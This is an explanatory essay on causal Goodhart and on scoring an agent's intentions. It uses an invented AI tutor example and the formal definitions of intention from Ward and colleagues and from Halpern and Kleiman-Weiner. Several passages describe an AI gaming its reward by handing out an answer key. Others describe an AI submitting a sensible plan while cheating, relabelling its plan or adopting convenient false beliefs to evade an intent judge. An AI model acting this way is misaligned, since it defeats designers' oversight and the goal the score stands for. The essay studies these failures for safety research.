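# Can scoring an agent's intentions prevent causal Goodhart failures?

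## Causal Goodhart and the proposal to score intentions

Causal Goodhart is a failure in which someone changes a measure, or something else correlated with a goal, and the goal does not follow because what they changed does not cause it. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives a classroom example. Students who sit near the front typically get better grades, but if a teacher moves the weakest students there, the link between seat and grade will probably vanish.

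The name comes from Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social indicators in the same decade. The best-known wording came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

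The problem arises in AI because designers train systems on scores that usually stand in for something harder to measure. One proposed remedy is to score the system's intentions along with its results. A person or another AI model reads the system's plan or reasons and takes points off if the plan aims at something that merely accompanies the goal. Process-based supervision, in which trainers reward individual steps as well as or instead of final results, is one example.

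### Observing and intervening

The goal is what the designer wants, and the metric is the measured quantity the designer uses in its place. Predicting how changing the metric will affect the goal requires a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that specify which variables determine which others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level depends on the connection and the knob, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether there is meat on the grill.

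An intervention sets a variable from outside. In the model, this means replacing the variable's usual equation with a fixed value and leaving every other equation alone. For example, someone could pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match, which would set the flame regardless of what the knob and igniter were doing. The meat would cook differently, but the knob would not move, because a change to the flame affects only what comes after it in the causal chain.

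Observing a variable permits inference about both its causes and its effects. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) uses the example of a garden sprinkler whose setting depends on the season. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained. If they turn it on themselves, the pavement still gets wet, but they learn nothing about the season.

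The standard notation distinguishes the two. E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, while E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average of Y when someone sets X to x. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) explains that these differ when an uncontrolled common cause affects both X and Y. They also differ when Y causes X, because setting X then does not change Y. Causal Goodhart amounts to using the first quantity to predict the result of setting X, which is given by the second.

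### Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy

The term "causal Goodhart" comes from Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who sorted Goodhart failures into four kinds. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) made this classification more formal. It describes a regulator who has a goal but lacks the knowledge to act on it directly, and so acts on a metric. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimization destroys the statistical relationship between the goal and the metric.

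Two of the four kinds can occur when the regulator only selects among existing cases, without changing any of them. In regressional Goodhart, choosing cases with a high metric also chooses cases with high measurement error, so the goal comes out lower than the metric suggests. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the metric to values so unusual that its old relationship with the goal no longer holds.

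Much of the formal work on Goodhart's law concerns selection. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), for example, models optimization as considering only cases where the metric exceeds a threshold m, then raising m. In the "strong" form, the expected goal falls to its minimum as m rises. In the "benign" form, the metric and the goal stop correlating, but the goal keeps increasing. Nobody changes the metric directly in this model, so it doesn't need to specify the direction of causation between metric and goal.

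Causal Goodhart begins when the regulator intervenes. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases by the point at which the regulator does so:

- **A shared cause.** Some variable X causes both the goal and the metric, and the regulator sets X. Their example is a teacher whose students take two tests with correlated results. If the teacher trains general test-taking skill, one of the traits behind both results changes, and the scores probably correlate less than before.
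- **An intermediary.** The goal affects X, X affects the metric, and the regulator sets X. The goal and the metric are now independent. One might picture a teacher who dictates exam answers: understanding normally shapes the answers and the answers earn the marks, but now the marks rise whatever the students understand.
- **The metric itself.** The regulator sets the metric and touches nothing else, as when a teacher alters the grades.

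The shared-cause case is much milder than the others. Setting a shared cause can raise the goal and the metric together, and Manheim and Garrabrant say the outcome need not be worse than with no optimization at all. But the metric becomes less useful for further decisions. So a weakened correlation does not by itself show that someone had a bad plan.

MIRI's *New paper*, a blog post announcing the taxonomy, gives a shorter definition, which is that intervening on a proxy may fail to affect the goal when the correlation between them is not causal. Its example is a person who notices that basketball skill correlates with height and takes up basketball to grow taller. This definition is convenient because it also covers correlates that nobody has adopted as an official metric.

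Sources disagree about whether causal Goodhart requires a mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant say it does not. A builder who uses a wind-speed model to site windmills may understand the wind perfectly well, yet enough windmills will slow the wind and invalidate the model. But Manheim's follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, calls causal Goodhart "always a mistake of understanding". Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* goes further and traces every Goodhart failure to a misunderstanding of how intervention, target and measurement relate causally. On that view, the windmill builder erred by leaving the effect of the windmills out of the model. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude more narrowly, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, that a learner that ignores the causal structure behind its data can end up with a metric out of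 line with the goal.

Specifying whose understanding is at issue resolves much of this disagreement. An agent can know exactly what its action will do while the person who chose the metric does not. Manheim and Garrabrant treat that situation separately. They define causal Goodhart in terms of the regulator's own action, and use "cobra effect" for cases where another agent responds to an incentive the regulator offers. The name refers to a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In what they call the normal cobra effect, the agent finds and changes a cause of the metric that was "unobserved or constant" when the regulator studied the system. They classify this as adversarial Goodhart, the fourth of Garrabrant's kinds, but note that it is a form of causal Goodhart by metric manipulation.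 The same link breaks whether the regulator or another agent acts, so "causal Goodhart" can describe both cases.

### An invented example: the AI tutor

Both versions appear in the following invented example. An AI tutor teaches a class, and its reward is the students' test score M. The designer wants the students to understand the subject, and G stands for their understanding. Practice P causes understanding. Neat homework N is an effect of understanding, because students who follow the material hand in tidier work. There is also an answer key K, which raises the score and does nothing else. The equations are:

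G = P + e₁

N = G + e₂

M = G + K

e₁ and e₂ stand for everything else that affects understanding and neatness. P, e₁ and e₂ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. In the past data no student had the answer key, so K = 0 and the test score matched understanding exactly. A designer who looked at those data would have found no fault with the metric.

Suppose the tutor can choose one of three plans, each of which raises one variable by three units. The penalty, in points of score, is 2 for more practice, 0.5 for tidying the homework, and 0.1 for passing on the answer key.

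A tutor that knows only the past data might run a regression, which fits the line that best predicts one variable from another. The slope for predicting understanding (G) from neatness (N) is the covariance of G and N divided by the variance of N. G has variance 1 + 1 = 2. N is G plus unrelated noise, so its variance is 2 + 1 = 3 and its covariance with G equals the variance of G. The slope is therefore 2/3, and a three-unit rise in neatness predicts a two-unit rise in understanding.

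The prediction E[G | N = 3] = 2 is right for a student whose homework turns out three units neater than average without any help. It is wrong if the tutor has tidied the homework, because that intervention replaces the equation N = G + e₂ with N = 3 and leaves the equation for G unchanged, so E[G | do(N = 3)] = 0. Practice differs from neatness because it causes understanding, so E[G | P = 3] and E[G | do(P = 3)] both equal 3.

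| Plan | Cost | Change in understanding predicted from past data | Actual change in understanding | Actual change in score | Score gained minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise practice by 3 | 2 | +3 | +3 | +3 | +1 |
| Raise neatness by 3 | 0.5 | +2 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Raise answer key by 3 | 0.1 | none possible, since K never varied | 0 | +3 | +2.9 |

The tutor that relies on past correlations picks neatness because it expects a net gain of 1.5 (two points minus a deduction of 0.5), compared with a net gain of only 1 from practice. Comparing the strength of the correlations would not prevent this mistake either. Neatness correlates with understanding at about 0.82, even though improving it does not improve understanding, while practice correlates at about 0.71.

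A tutor that knows the equations avoids this error but makes a worse choice from the designer's point of view. It picks the answer key, which nets 2.9 points, while practice nets 1 and tidying homework gains nothing. This is a normal cobra effect because K was constant in the data the designer used to judge the metric, and the tutor changes it. If every student gets the key, all scores rise by 3, so the ranking of students stays the same but the average no longer reflects what they understand. If a random half of the class gets it, the ranking also becomes less accurate, and the correlation between score and understanding falls from 1 to about 0.69.

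Even the good plan weakens the correlation between neatness and understanding. If the tutor brings every student's practice to the same high level, practice no longer accounts for any differences between students, and the correlation drops from about 0.82 to about 0.71. A rule against breaking correlations would therefore penalize this plan too.

### A learning agent that pressed the barometer

Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, used standard software to produce an error similar to the neatness error, which may seem too crude for a trained system. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding its actions. Ashton's agent is a simulated dog in Scotland that must decide when to go for a walk and whether to wear a coat. High air pressure makes sunshine likely and also produces a high reading on a barometer in the house. The barometer has a button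 that sets the reading to high whatever the pressure is. The dog earns 8 points for going out in the sun without a coat and 4 for wearing the coat in the rain. It loses 8 points for wearing the coat in the sun or going without it in the rain, and 1 point for each period it spends waiting or pressing the button.

Ashton trained two common algorithms, A2C and DQN, ten times each with the true pressure hidden from the dog. Each algorithm learned the same strategy in all ten of its runs. A2C waited for a naturally high reading and averaged 4.15 points, while DQN pressed the button when the reading was low, then walked out without a coat, and averaged 2.05. When Ashton let pressure persist from one period to the next, so that the current weather also carried some information, the gap widened, with A2C averaging 3.58 and DQN 0.87.

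Ashton hypothesizes that DQN fails because it learns from a store of past experience that does not record whether the dog had just pressed the button, so genuine high readings are mixed with forced ones. On this account, DQN learns something close to the average result given a high reading, when it needs the average result of setting the reading to high. This was one toy problem with default settings, and A2C got it right, so the experiment shows that the error can happen but gives little evidence of how common it is.

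The reward in this experiment measured the actual goal, the quality of the walk, and pressing the button earned less reward. The neatness plan also earns less, since the tutor loses 0.5 and the score doesn't rise. An agent that experiments and keeps track of its own actions can discover such an error from results alone, although DQN failed to do so over 100,000 practice episodes. With the answer key, experimenting makes matters worse, because a tutor that tries all three plans and compares the scores will drop the neat homework and settle on the key.

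### Adding intentions to the score

Practice and the answer key each raise the score, M, by exactly 3, so no rule based only on M can distinguish them, even if the designer rescales or caps it. The designer could look for a better measure of understanding, but that measure will also have causes other than understanding that a tutor could exploit. The alternative is to evaluate how the tutor intends to raise the score.

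Several earlier suggestions resemble this proposal. Manheim's advice on metrics includes "causal forethought", working out in advance how the measured quantity relates to the goal, and "soft metrics", which combine a number with human judgment. A forum comment under Manheim's post on AI risks, *Brainstorming approaches to working with causal goodhart*, applies a similar idea to AI systems and calls it "causal transparency". The AI explains how its plan will influence the proxy, and a human checks whether the plan bypasses the goal. In the commenter's example, the goal is happiness, the proxy is the score on an online questionnaire, and the AI plans to hack the questionnaire, which a human can see is wrong without understanding how the hack works.

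An intent term turns this check into part of the score:

S = M + λJ(plan)

J is the rating a human or machine judge gives the agent's plan, and the positive number λ sets how much that rating counts. More generally, an intent term is any part of an agent's score that depends on its reasons, plan or steps, and not only on results. Adding the term changes which plans score well without changing the metric itself.

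In the tutor example, one can calculate how large λ must be. If the judge gives 0 to an acceptable plan and −1 to a plan that aims at a mere correlate or at the score alone, practice still nets 1 point and the answer key nets 2.9 − λ, so the informed tutor chooses practice once λ exceeds 1.9. The tutor that trusts past correlations expects 1.5 − λ from tidying homework, so it switches to practice once λ exceeds 0.5. These thresholds depend on the example's invented numbers, but in general the penalty must outweigh whatever the agent expects to gain from the bad plan, so it must be large when there is an easy and effective way to raise the metric.

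This arithmetic assumes that the judge rates every plan correctly, which leaves three questions open. One is what J can encode. "Aims at the score alone" is easy to write, but a tutor that assigns practice also expects the score to rise, so the judge needs a definition that separates effects the tutor aims at from those it merely foresees.

The judge also needs enough causal knowledge to recognize a bad plan. Anyone can see what is wrong with handing out the answer key, which comes close to reward tampering (inappropriate influence by the agent on the process that produces its reward). But to mark down the neat-homework plan, the judge has to know that neatness does not cause understanding. A judge who has only the same past data as the tutor may find the plan just as attractive. A reply to the causal-transparency comment objects that the check requires humans to understand the domain, and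 that in existing systems they too often do not.

The judge J rates the plan that the tutor submits, which may not give the tutor's real reasons. A tutor that writes a sensible plan about practice and then hands out the answer key gets the full score of 3 with no penalty, whatever the value of λ.

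## Intention defined in a causal model

To mark down plans that aim only at the score, a judge needs a way to tell what a plan aims at. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), there is still no consensus on a formal definition of intention. Shoham and Leyton-Brown, who wrote a well-known book on multi-agent systems, called the attempt to find one "the road to hell".

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition that suits the tutor best. The definition uses the same kind of causal model as the tutor's equations and treats an intention as part of the reason an agent chose one action over another.

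### The guarantee test

Suppose an agent chose action a instead of a′, and a had some outcome o. Now imagine that a′ was certain to produce o as well. If that would make a′ just as good for the agent as a, then the agent intended o. For example, Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends them to grow.

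In Ward and colleagues' main example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. To apply the test with invented numbers, suppose the payout is worth 100 to Bob and the effort and risk of starting the fire reduce that by 10, so the fire nets 90 and doing nothing nets 0. If the payout were certain without a fire, doing nothing would be worth 100 and Bob would not start one, so he intended to collect the payout. If the loss of the car were certain without a fire, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and Bob would still start one, so he did not intend the loss, though he foresaw it.

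The test also counts the means to an end as intended. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. It values these steps only as ways to get the coffee. If the beans were certain to turn up anyway, a plan that skipped fetching them would do just as well, so the robot intends to get the beans. The same reasoning shows that it intends the other steps. AI safety researchers call such steps instrumental goals. This matters here because a tutor that cares only about scores can intend understanding only as an instrumental goal.

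The simple version of the test fails when an agent has several reasons to act and would still act if any one of them were removed. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes a man who plants a bomb where two people are having lunch and gains 50 units of utility from each death. If one of them were certain to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so the simple test implies that he intended neither death.

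The solution is to guarantee several outcomes at once. An outcome is intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative as good as the chosen action, and no smaller part of the set would do the same. Ward and colleagues imagine a donor who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax bill, and who would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. She intends all three, but she doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because guaranteeing the three benefits would make keeping the money as good even without it.

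A further refinement deals with luck. A spy in an enemy navy wants to send its submarines into a minefield, which lies to the east or the west depending on chance. Sometimes the spy's signal fails and a submarine picks a direction at random. If it then enters the minefield, the spy gets what he wanted but did not intentionally cause it. So the definition ties each outcome to a setting, meaning one complete way chance could turn out. The test guarantees an outcome only in certain settings, and again uses the smallest set that is sufficient.

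### The formal condition

The full definition covers policies, which are rules for what to do given what the agent observes. The model divides its variables into the agent's decision, its utilities, and everything else. Suppose the agent follows policy π and could have followed π̂ instead. It intends a variable's outcome in a given setting if that variable belongs to some set Y, and that setting to some collection W, for which

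EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with Y held in W at the values it takes under π)

and removing anything from Y or W would make the inequality false. EU stands for expected utility. The left side is what the agent expects from the policy it chose. The right side is what it would expect from the other policy after an intervention that sets Y to the values it would have had under π. In Bob's case the inequality is 90 ≤ 100 when Y is the payout, which is true, and 90 ≤ 0 when Y is the car, which is false.

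Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if it lies on a directed path (a chain of arrows from cause to effect) from the agent's decision to its utility. An outcome gives the agent no reason to choose one way or the other if the decision cannot affect it or if it makes no difference to the agent's utility. In the garage case, one path runs from the fire to the payout to Bob's utility. The fire also affects the car, but no path leads from the car to Bob's utility.

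For any diagram with such a path, the agent intends the outcome under some equations and probabilities but may not under others. Establishing that the agent intends the outcome therefore requires the full comparison, although a causal diagram alone can rule the intention out.

The answer also depends on which alternative π̂ stands for. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man choosing between two jobs that each pay $1,000. He takes the one that would impress his girlfriend over the one that would please his parents. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but if it is the other job, he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money either way. They suggest that doing nothing is often the natural alternative, and that it sometimes makes sense to add the option society regards as the moral one.

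All of this assumes the agent has a causal model and reliably picks the best policy according to it. Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how well language models fit that description. They also offer a behavioural version of the definition, which infers intentions from how a system reacts when an outcome becomes certain.

### What changed from the earlier definition

Much of this account comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who define intention in two stages. In the first, an agent intends to *affect* a variable if the variable passes roughly the test above, without the refinement about settings. In the second, it intends to *bring about* a particular value of that variable if it also considers the value possible and no other possible value would give it higher expected utility. They need the second stage for cases such as a surgeon whose lung cancer patient dies after surgery. The surgeon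 intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the patient to die.

Ward and colleagues keep the idea behind the first stage but replace the second, because under the requirement of the best possible value, an agent can intend things it cannot influence, and it can fail to intend the thing that explains its choice. Their example is an algorithm that recommends videos and gains utility when the user watches. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result the algorithm can get but one it cannot cause. Under the earlier definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep, and does not intend the ordinary viewing that its recommendations produce.

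Tying outcomes to settings reverses both verdicts. If the user would have fallen asleep whatever the algorithm did, guaranteeing the outcome in that setting adds nothing, so the minimality condition removes that guarantee. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. The tutor can now intend the ordinary improvement it works for, even if an unusually easy exam would have raised the scores further.

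### The three tutor plans

In the tutor's world, understanding raises both the neatness of homework and the test score, while the answer key raises only the score. The tutor's utility is the score gained minus the cost of the plan, and the natural comparison is doing nothing, which has utility 0. The random influences on understanding and neatness are the same under every plan, so we can leave them out of the arithmetic.

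Suppose first that the answer key is locked away and the tutor chooses practice, which nets 1. If understanding were certain to rise by three units anyway, doing nothing would add three points to the score with nothing to subtract, for a net of 3. That is more than practice nets, so the tutor intends the students to understand. It foresees neater homework but does not intend it, because neatness has no effect on the score, and doing nothing would still net 0 even if neatness were guaranteed.

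A tutor that hands out the answer key nets 2.9. Under this definition, it intends the higher score, because doing nothing would be worth 3, more than 2.9, if that score were guaranteed. It does not intend the student's level of understanding, because handing out the key leaves that level unchanged, and doing nothing would still be worth 0 if the same level were guaranteed. The causal diagram alone could not show this difference, because understanding lies on a path from the tutor's decision to its reward through the practice it could have assigned.

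With the neat-homework plan, the tutor's intention depends on what it believes. Suppose it believes that neatness causes understanding, and takes the rate from past data: two-thirds of a unit of understanding for each unit of neatness. In its model, tidying the homework raises both understanding and the score by 2, for a net gain of 1.5. If understanding were certain to rise by that much anyway, doing nothing would be better, at 2. So this tutor also intends to raise understanding, even though its plan does not actually do so.

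| Plan | Net gain the tutor expects | Value of doing nothing if the plan's expected effect on understanding were certain | Does the tutor intend understanding? | Actual change in understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 1 | 3 | Yes | +3 |
| Answer key | 2.9 | 0 | No | 0 |
| Neat homework, believed to cause understanding | 1.5 | 2 | Yes | 0 |

The last row would change if the tutor believed that examiners simply give tidy students higher marks. The plan and its expected gain would be the same, but the tutor would not intend to improve understanding. A judge therefore cannot infer the intention from the action alone, even if the judge knows exactly what the action does.

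These results suggest setting the intent term J to 0 if the tutor intends understanding and −1 if it doesn't. With λ above 1.9, the informed tutor then switches from the answer key to practice. But the rule has a loophole if the tutor can combine the two plans. Using both raises the score by 6, and subtracting 2.1 for the two actions leaves 3.9. If only the gain in understanding or only the effect of the key were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 3, which is less than 3.9. If both were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 6, which is more. The tutor therefore intends both effects, and J is 0 because one of them is understanding.

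A stricter rule closes the loophole by penalizing any intended step that, in the tutor's own model, raises the score without going through understanding. This rule covers the answer key whether or not the tutor also assigns practice. It requires a larger penalty, with λ above 2.9, to make practice alone the better choice.

The judge also has to compare each plan with the right alternative. If the judge compares the answer key with practice, it won't count raising the score among the tutor's intentions, because practice would have raised the score just as much. The judge would correctly conclude that the tutor wanted to save effort, but it would miss the cheating.

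### Mistaken plans and cheating plans

The neat-homework tutor escapes the penalty because intention depends on the agent's beliefs. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with an old philosophical case. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him this way, because he believed the pedestrian was someone else.

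So intention depends on the causal structure the agent believes in. A cheating plan reaches the score by a route that bypasses the goal, and the agent's own model includes that route. In a mistaken plan, the agent's model contains a route through the goal that does not exist in the world. An intent term based on this definition can separate cheating from honest effort. But no value of λ will stop the mistaken tutor from tidying homework, because the term cannot distinguish true causal beliefs from false ones. In Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, it can address the cobra effect, where an agent knowingly exploits the metric, but not the plain version of causal Goodhart.

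Criminal law draws a similar line. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) reviews English and American law and finds that courts judge intent by what the accused actually foresaw. In 1960 the House of Lords tried an objective standard in *DPP v Smith*, holding that people intend the natural consequences of their actions. The law soon abandoned this standard because it brought intention too close to gross negligence and blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. People who should have foreseen the consequences but didn't fall under lesser categories such as negligence, which do have objective elements.

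Intent also doesn't depend on success. In one of Ashton's examples, someone plants a bomb on a plane without knowing that the police have sold them a dud. Their intent is the same as it would have been with a real bomb. The neat-homework tutor is a harmless counterpart, since it still intends to teach even though its plan could never have worked. To penalize the tutor, the judge would need something like a charge of negligence, which means comparing the tutor's causal beliefs with better ones.

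Judging agents by their own beliefs can also be abused. Ashton points out that an algorithm might use a wrong estimate of its action's effects to avoid intending a crime, or might learn a model of the world that suits its objectives. Suppose a tutor came to believe that students learn the subject by reading the answer key, and that their scores rise for that reason. It would then hand out the key intending students to understand the subject, and would keep the full 2.9 points with no penalty. A tutor with accurate beliefs would earn only 1, from practice, so training on the combined score would favour the false belief. Ashton raises this as a possibility and reports no case of it, but the difference in scores is a reason to worry about accepting sincerity as a defence.

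### Using the goal and valuing it

Even when the tutor's beliefs are true and its plan is good, intending the goal as a means is different from valuing it. The score-seeking tutor intends understanding the way the coffee robot intends to get beans. The tutor will switch plans if someone leaves the answer key unlocked and no judge is watching.

A second tutor's utility is the students' understanding minus the cost of the plan. Practice is also worth 1 to this tutor, and understanding passes the guarantee test with the same numbers, 3 against 1. But the answer key is worth −0.1 to it, so it would leave an unlocked key alone. A judge who sees only that both tutors assign practice and intend understanding has no basis for predicting which of them will cheat later.

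The definition can distinguish the two tutors if the judge also asks about the score. If the higher score were guaranteed without any practice, doing nothing would be worth 3 to the score-seeker and 0 to the other tutor, so only the score-seeker intends the score. But the judge can hardly penalize that intention, because the designer rewards the tutor for the score, and any tutor that tries to maximize S = M + λJ will intend to raise M.

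### Side effects the agent foresees

The guarantee test captures what lawyers call direct intent, but it leaves out harm that the agent knows it will cause but gains nothing from. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, gives the example of a plane's owner who puts a bomb on it to collect the insurance, knowing that everyone on board will die. The payout is worth 100 to the owner, going shopping instead is worth 1, and the deaths have some negative value. The owner would go shopping if the payout were guaranteed anyway, but would still plant the bomb if the deaths were, so under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition the owner does not intend the deaths. The test in Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same result for the same reason.

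An English jury can still convict the bomber of murder, because it may find intention if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant knew it. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have adopted in part, such a person acts "knowingly", one level below "purposely". Ashton turns this into a formal definition of oblique, or indirect, intent. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it considers the effect almost certain given its action, or almost certain given that its plan succeeds. The second clause covers a bomb with only a 1.5% chance of exploding, because the deaths are bound to happen if the owner's plan succeeds.

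This difference matters for how a designer words the intent term. The tutor that hands out the answer key foresees that its students will stay ignorant but does not intend it. A rule against intending harm would therefore permit this plan, so forbidding it takes a rule about how the tutor raises the score. That rule can still miss harmful side effects. If the extra practice makes the students lose sleep, for example, the tutor does not intend that loss, because it has no effect on the score. An intent term limited to direct intent then gives the tutor no reason to look for a gentler schedule.

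Scoring oblique intent as well would fill that gap, and oblique intent is easier to judge in one respect. Ashton's definition doesn't refer to the agent's utility function, so once it is clear that the agent was pursuing some other outcome, the judge needs to know only what the agent expected to happen. But the definition covers far too many outcomes. People who go to the dentist obliquely intend their own pain. A tutor that brings every student up to the same level of practice foreseeably weakens the correlation between neatness and understanding, which is harmless. The judge would need a separate list of the side effects that count as harms, which can't be derived from the agent's intentions.

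### Describing the harm out of the plan

Philosophers have argued for decades about a related difficulty with the doctrine of double effect. According to this doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates it with a terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve, and a tactical bomber, who attacks a military target and foresees that the same number of civilians will die. Defenders of the doctrine condemn only the terror bomber.

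The terror bomber can make the same excuse, an objection known as the problem of closeness. *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* (2023) presents the argument that terror bombing requires only that the civilians appear dead, so a sophisticated terror bomber could claim that their actual deaths were a side effect of making them look dead. Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, describes the general pattern, in which what looked like an intended bad effect turns out to be an intended neutral effect with a foreseen bad effect closely attached. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, in *Quinn on Double Effect*, begin with a Talmudic saying that you can't cut off a chicken's head and then deny responsibility for its death. Most people share that reaction, but the Stanford entry reports that the problem has no clear resolution.

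Even under a formal definition, whether an agent intends an outcome can depend on which variables the model includes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track. The side track loops back to the main one, so the five survive only because the trolley hits a man on the loop and stops. If the model has one variable for hitting the man and another for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has only a variable for his death, and his death stops the trolley, that person intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention is "very much model dependent". Ward and colleagues' definition also works by fixing variables in a model, so it has the same weakness.

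The same thing happens with the answer key. Let B be the bogus marks, those not supported by understanding. One modeller might write the score as M = G + B, with the key supplying B. If the bogus marks were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 3, so the tutor intends them. Another modeller keeps the original equation, M = G + K, and calculates the bogus marks afterwards as B = M − G. B then has no influence on the score, so guaranteeing it leaves the value of doing nothing at 0, and the tutor does not intend it. Both models describe the same plan, and B equals 3 in each. A tutor that writes its own plan therefore has an incentive to use the second description.

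Some logicians think that intention depends on how an outcome is described. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, imagine a citizen of a monarchy where the monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies. She knows that "her taxes are paid" and "her paid taxes are spent on ceremonies" are always true together, yet she may intend only the first. They explain that she controls whether she pays but not how the monarch spends the money. That may be right about the citizen, but it gives the tutor little defense, because in the tutor's equations nobody else's choice comes between the answer key and the bogus marks.

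One response is to take the choice of description away from the agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the single-variable trolley model is appropriate when the person cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. A judge could similarly decide in advance which variables a plan must include and which ones always go together. Oblique intent also helps, because the bogus marks are certain once the tutor hands out the key, whichever equation defines them.

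The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a different response. His account depends on whether the agent deliberately involves people in something to further its purpose, and they are harmed partly as a result, even if the harm itself is of no use to the agent. The rule about routes to the score is similar. It depends on whether an intended step bypasses understanding, and the answer key does so under both equations, so relabelling the result makes no difference. A tutor could still evade the rule with a vaguer plan that combines practice and the answer key into one item called "exam preparation", which raises both understanding and scores. To catch that, the judge has to know enough about teaching to insist on separating the two.

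Human judges may also be biased. Experiments by Joshua Knobe, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. For example, someone might say that a bystander who diverts a trolley onto one worker to save five people merely foresees the worker's death, but that a bystander who does so to save a rare wildflower intends it, even though the death plays the same part in both plans. A judge who disapproves of answer keys might find a bad intention for that reason alone, and the rating J would then reflect the judge's opinion of the plan's effects more than the tutor's reasons.

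## What process-based supervision rewards

The guarantee test concerns what an agent is aiming at. In the main experiments on process-based supervision, the judges had the easier task of rating some visible feature of a step or plan. Their choice of feature determines whether the score can steer an agent toward the causes of a goal.

A judge can check whether each step is correct, meaning that it is true or follows from the steps before it. A judge can also forecast how useful the whole plan will be, assess the reason the agent gives for it, or check that it keeps to an allowed method, such as a rule against handing out answer keys. These ratings come apart when a judge applies them to the tutor's three plans:

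| What the judge scores | Practice | Answer key | Neat homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the steps | Passes | Passes if the key is accurate | Passes unless the plan claims that neatness causes understanding |
| Expected gain in understanding | +3 | 0 | 0, or +2 if the judge relies on past data |
| Stated reason | Passes | Depends on what the tutor writes | Passes |
| Allowed method (no answer keys) | Passes | Fails | Passes |

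Only the forecast of usefulness directly rewards acting on the cause. A judge who forecasts how much a plan will raise understanding is estimating E[G | do(plan)], so if the estimate is accurate, a plan that changes only a correlate of understanding earns no credit. The forecast has to be about understanding, because a judge who forecasts the test score instead would give the answer-key plan +3.

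Scoring a plan for correctness can convey the same instruction only if the plan states its causal assumptions. "Tidy the homework" contains no false statement, so a judge looking for errors has nothing to mark until the tutor adds "because neat work makes students understand". A rule about methods can convey the instruction if someone has already worked out which methods work through the cause. A stated reason shows only what the tutor claims to be aiming for.

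### The case for judging the process

Outcome-based supervision scores only the final result. Supporters of process-based supervision give two main reasons for the extra work of judging steps. One is that results can arrive too late to train on. Someone who asks an AI system whether iron supplements would help them can check today how it found and weighed the studies, but the effect on their health may take years to appear. The other is Goodhart's law. Training on results rewards anything that makes them look good, including interfering with how people measure them.

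Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, say that judges tend to select steps they understand, so the system should be easier for people to follow. The main drawback is that the approach relies on judges understanding the steps. For example, a company can train a system to lay out computer chips by measuring the power consumption and area of the finished design, but judging every step would take detailed expertise. Uesato and colleagues recommend scoring outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists, and scoring the process otherwise. Critics doubt that developers will follow this advice, because training a whole system on one overall metric usually raises that metric more than scoring the process does.

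The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed replacing the agent's goal with the judge's opinion. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a human called Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh gives higher ratings to actions he expects to have better consequences, so his rating is a forecast of how useful the action will be.

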